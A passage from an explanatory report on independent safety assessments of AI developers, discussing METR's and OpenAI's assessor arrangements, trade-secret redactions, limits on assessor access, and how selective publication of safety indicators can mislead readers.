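The last row matters most for an assessment across deployments. The researchers in the pilot received totals from real conversations, but only from consumer plans. METR can investigate far more inside Anthropic, but it can't investigate customers' data. Under these arrangements, no outsider could check a claim like the example's 5 failures per 10,000 conversations in customers' products.

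### Trade secrets and selective disclosure

Anthropic withholds some information because it could help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets, such as details of computing power and training. Both companies also worry that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. These concerns are real, but a person familiar with past dealings, quoted in the same article, points out that the secrets often overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk.

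METR's first report under the new arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is a clear example. It examines how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that the information could speed up other developers. METR listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore have a better idea of how much they are taking on trust than they do with OpenAI's 0.07%, but they still can't check the reasoning.

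Critics of OpenAI's programme say the company controls too much of what the assessors can find. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says assessors can't read the company's internal messages and only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't pre-approved. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

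Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation wouldn't give OpenAI the final say on much of what it covers. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed made a similar point, saying the structure makes it easy for the company to hide whatever it wants. They know the company well but may hold a grudge. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) support the general concern, warning that limited access, information and time can make outside evaluations less rigorous.

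Selective publication can mislead readers even when every published figure is accurate. Suppose a developer tracks 20 indicators and the system's safety hasn't changed. Chance alone will make about ten of them look better than last time. If the developer publishes only those ten, readers will conclude that the system has become safer. The right to say what a company redacted doesn't solve this, because leaving an indicator out of the report from the start isn't a redaction. A better safeguard is for the developer to publish its list of indicators in advance, and for an evaluator to confirm that the report includes results for all of them.

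An evaluator with access like METR's could also check much of the example's 0.03% without seeing customer data. It could compare the list of deployments with computing records, read the sampling code, and run conversations with known unsafe doses through the grader. For the app, it would then only have to read the conversations that the grader flagged. For the second channel, the evaluator would need the customers' permission as well as the developer's.
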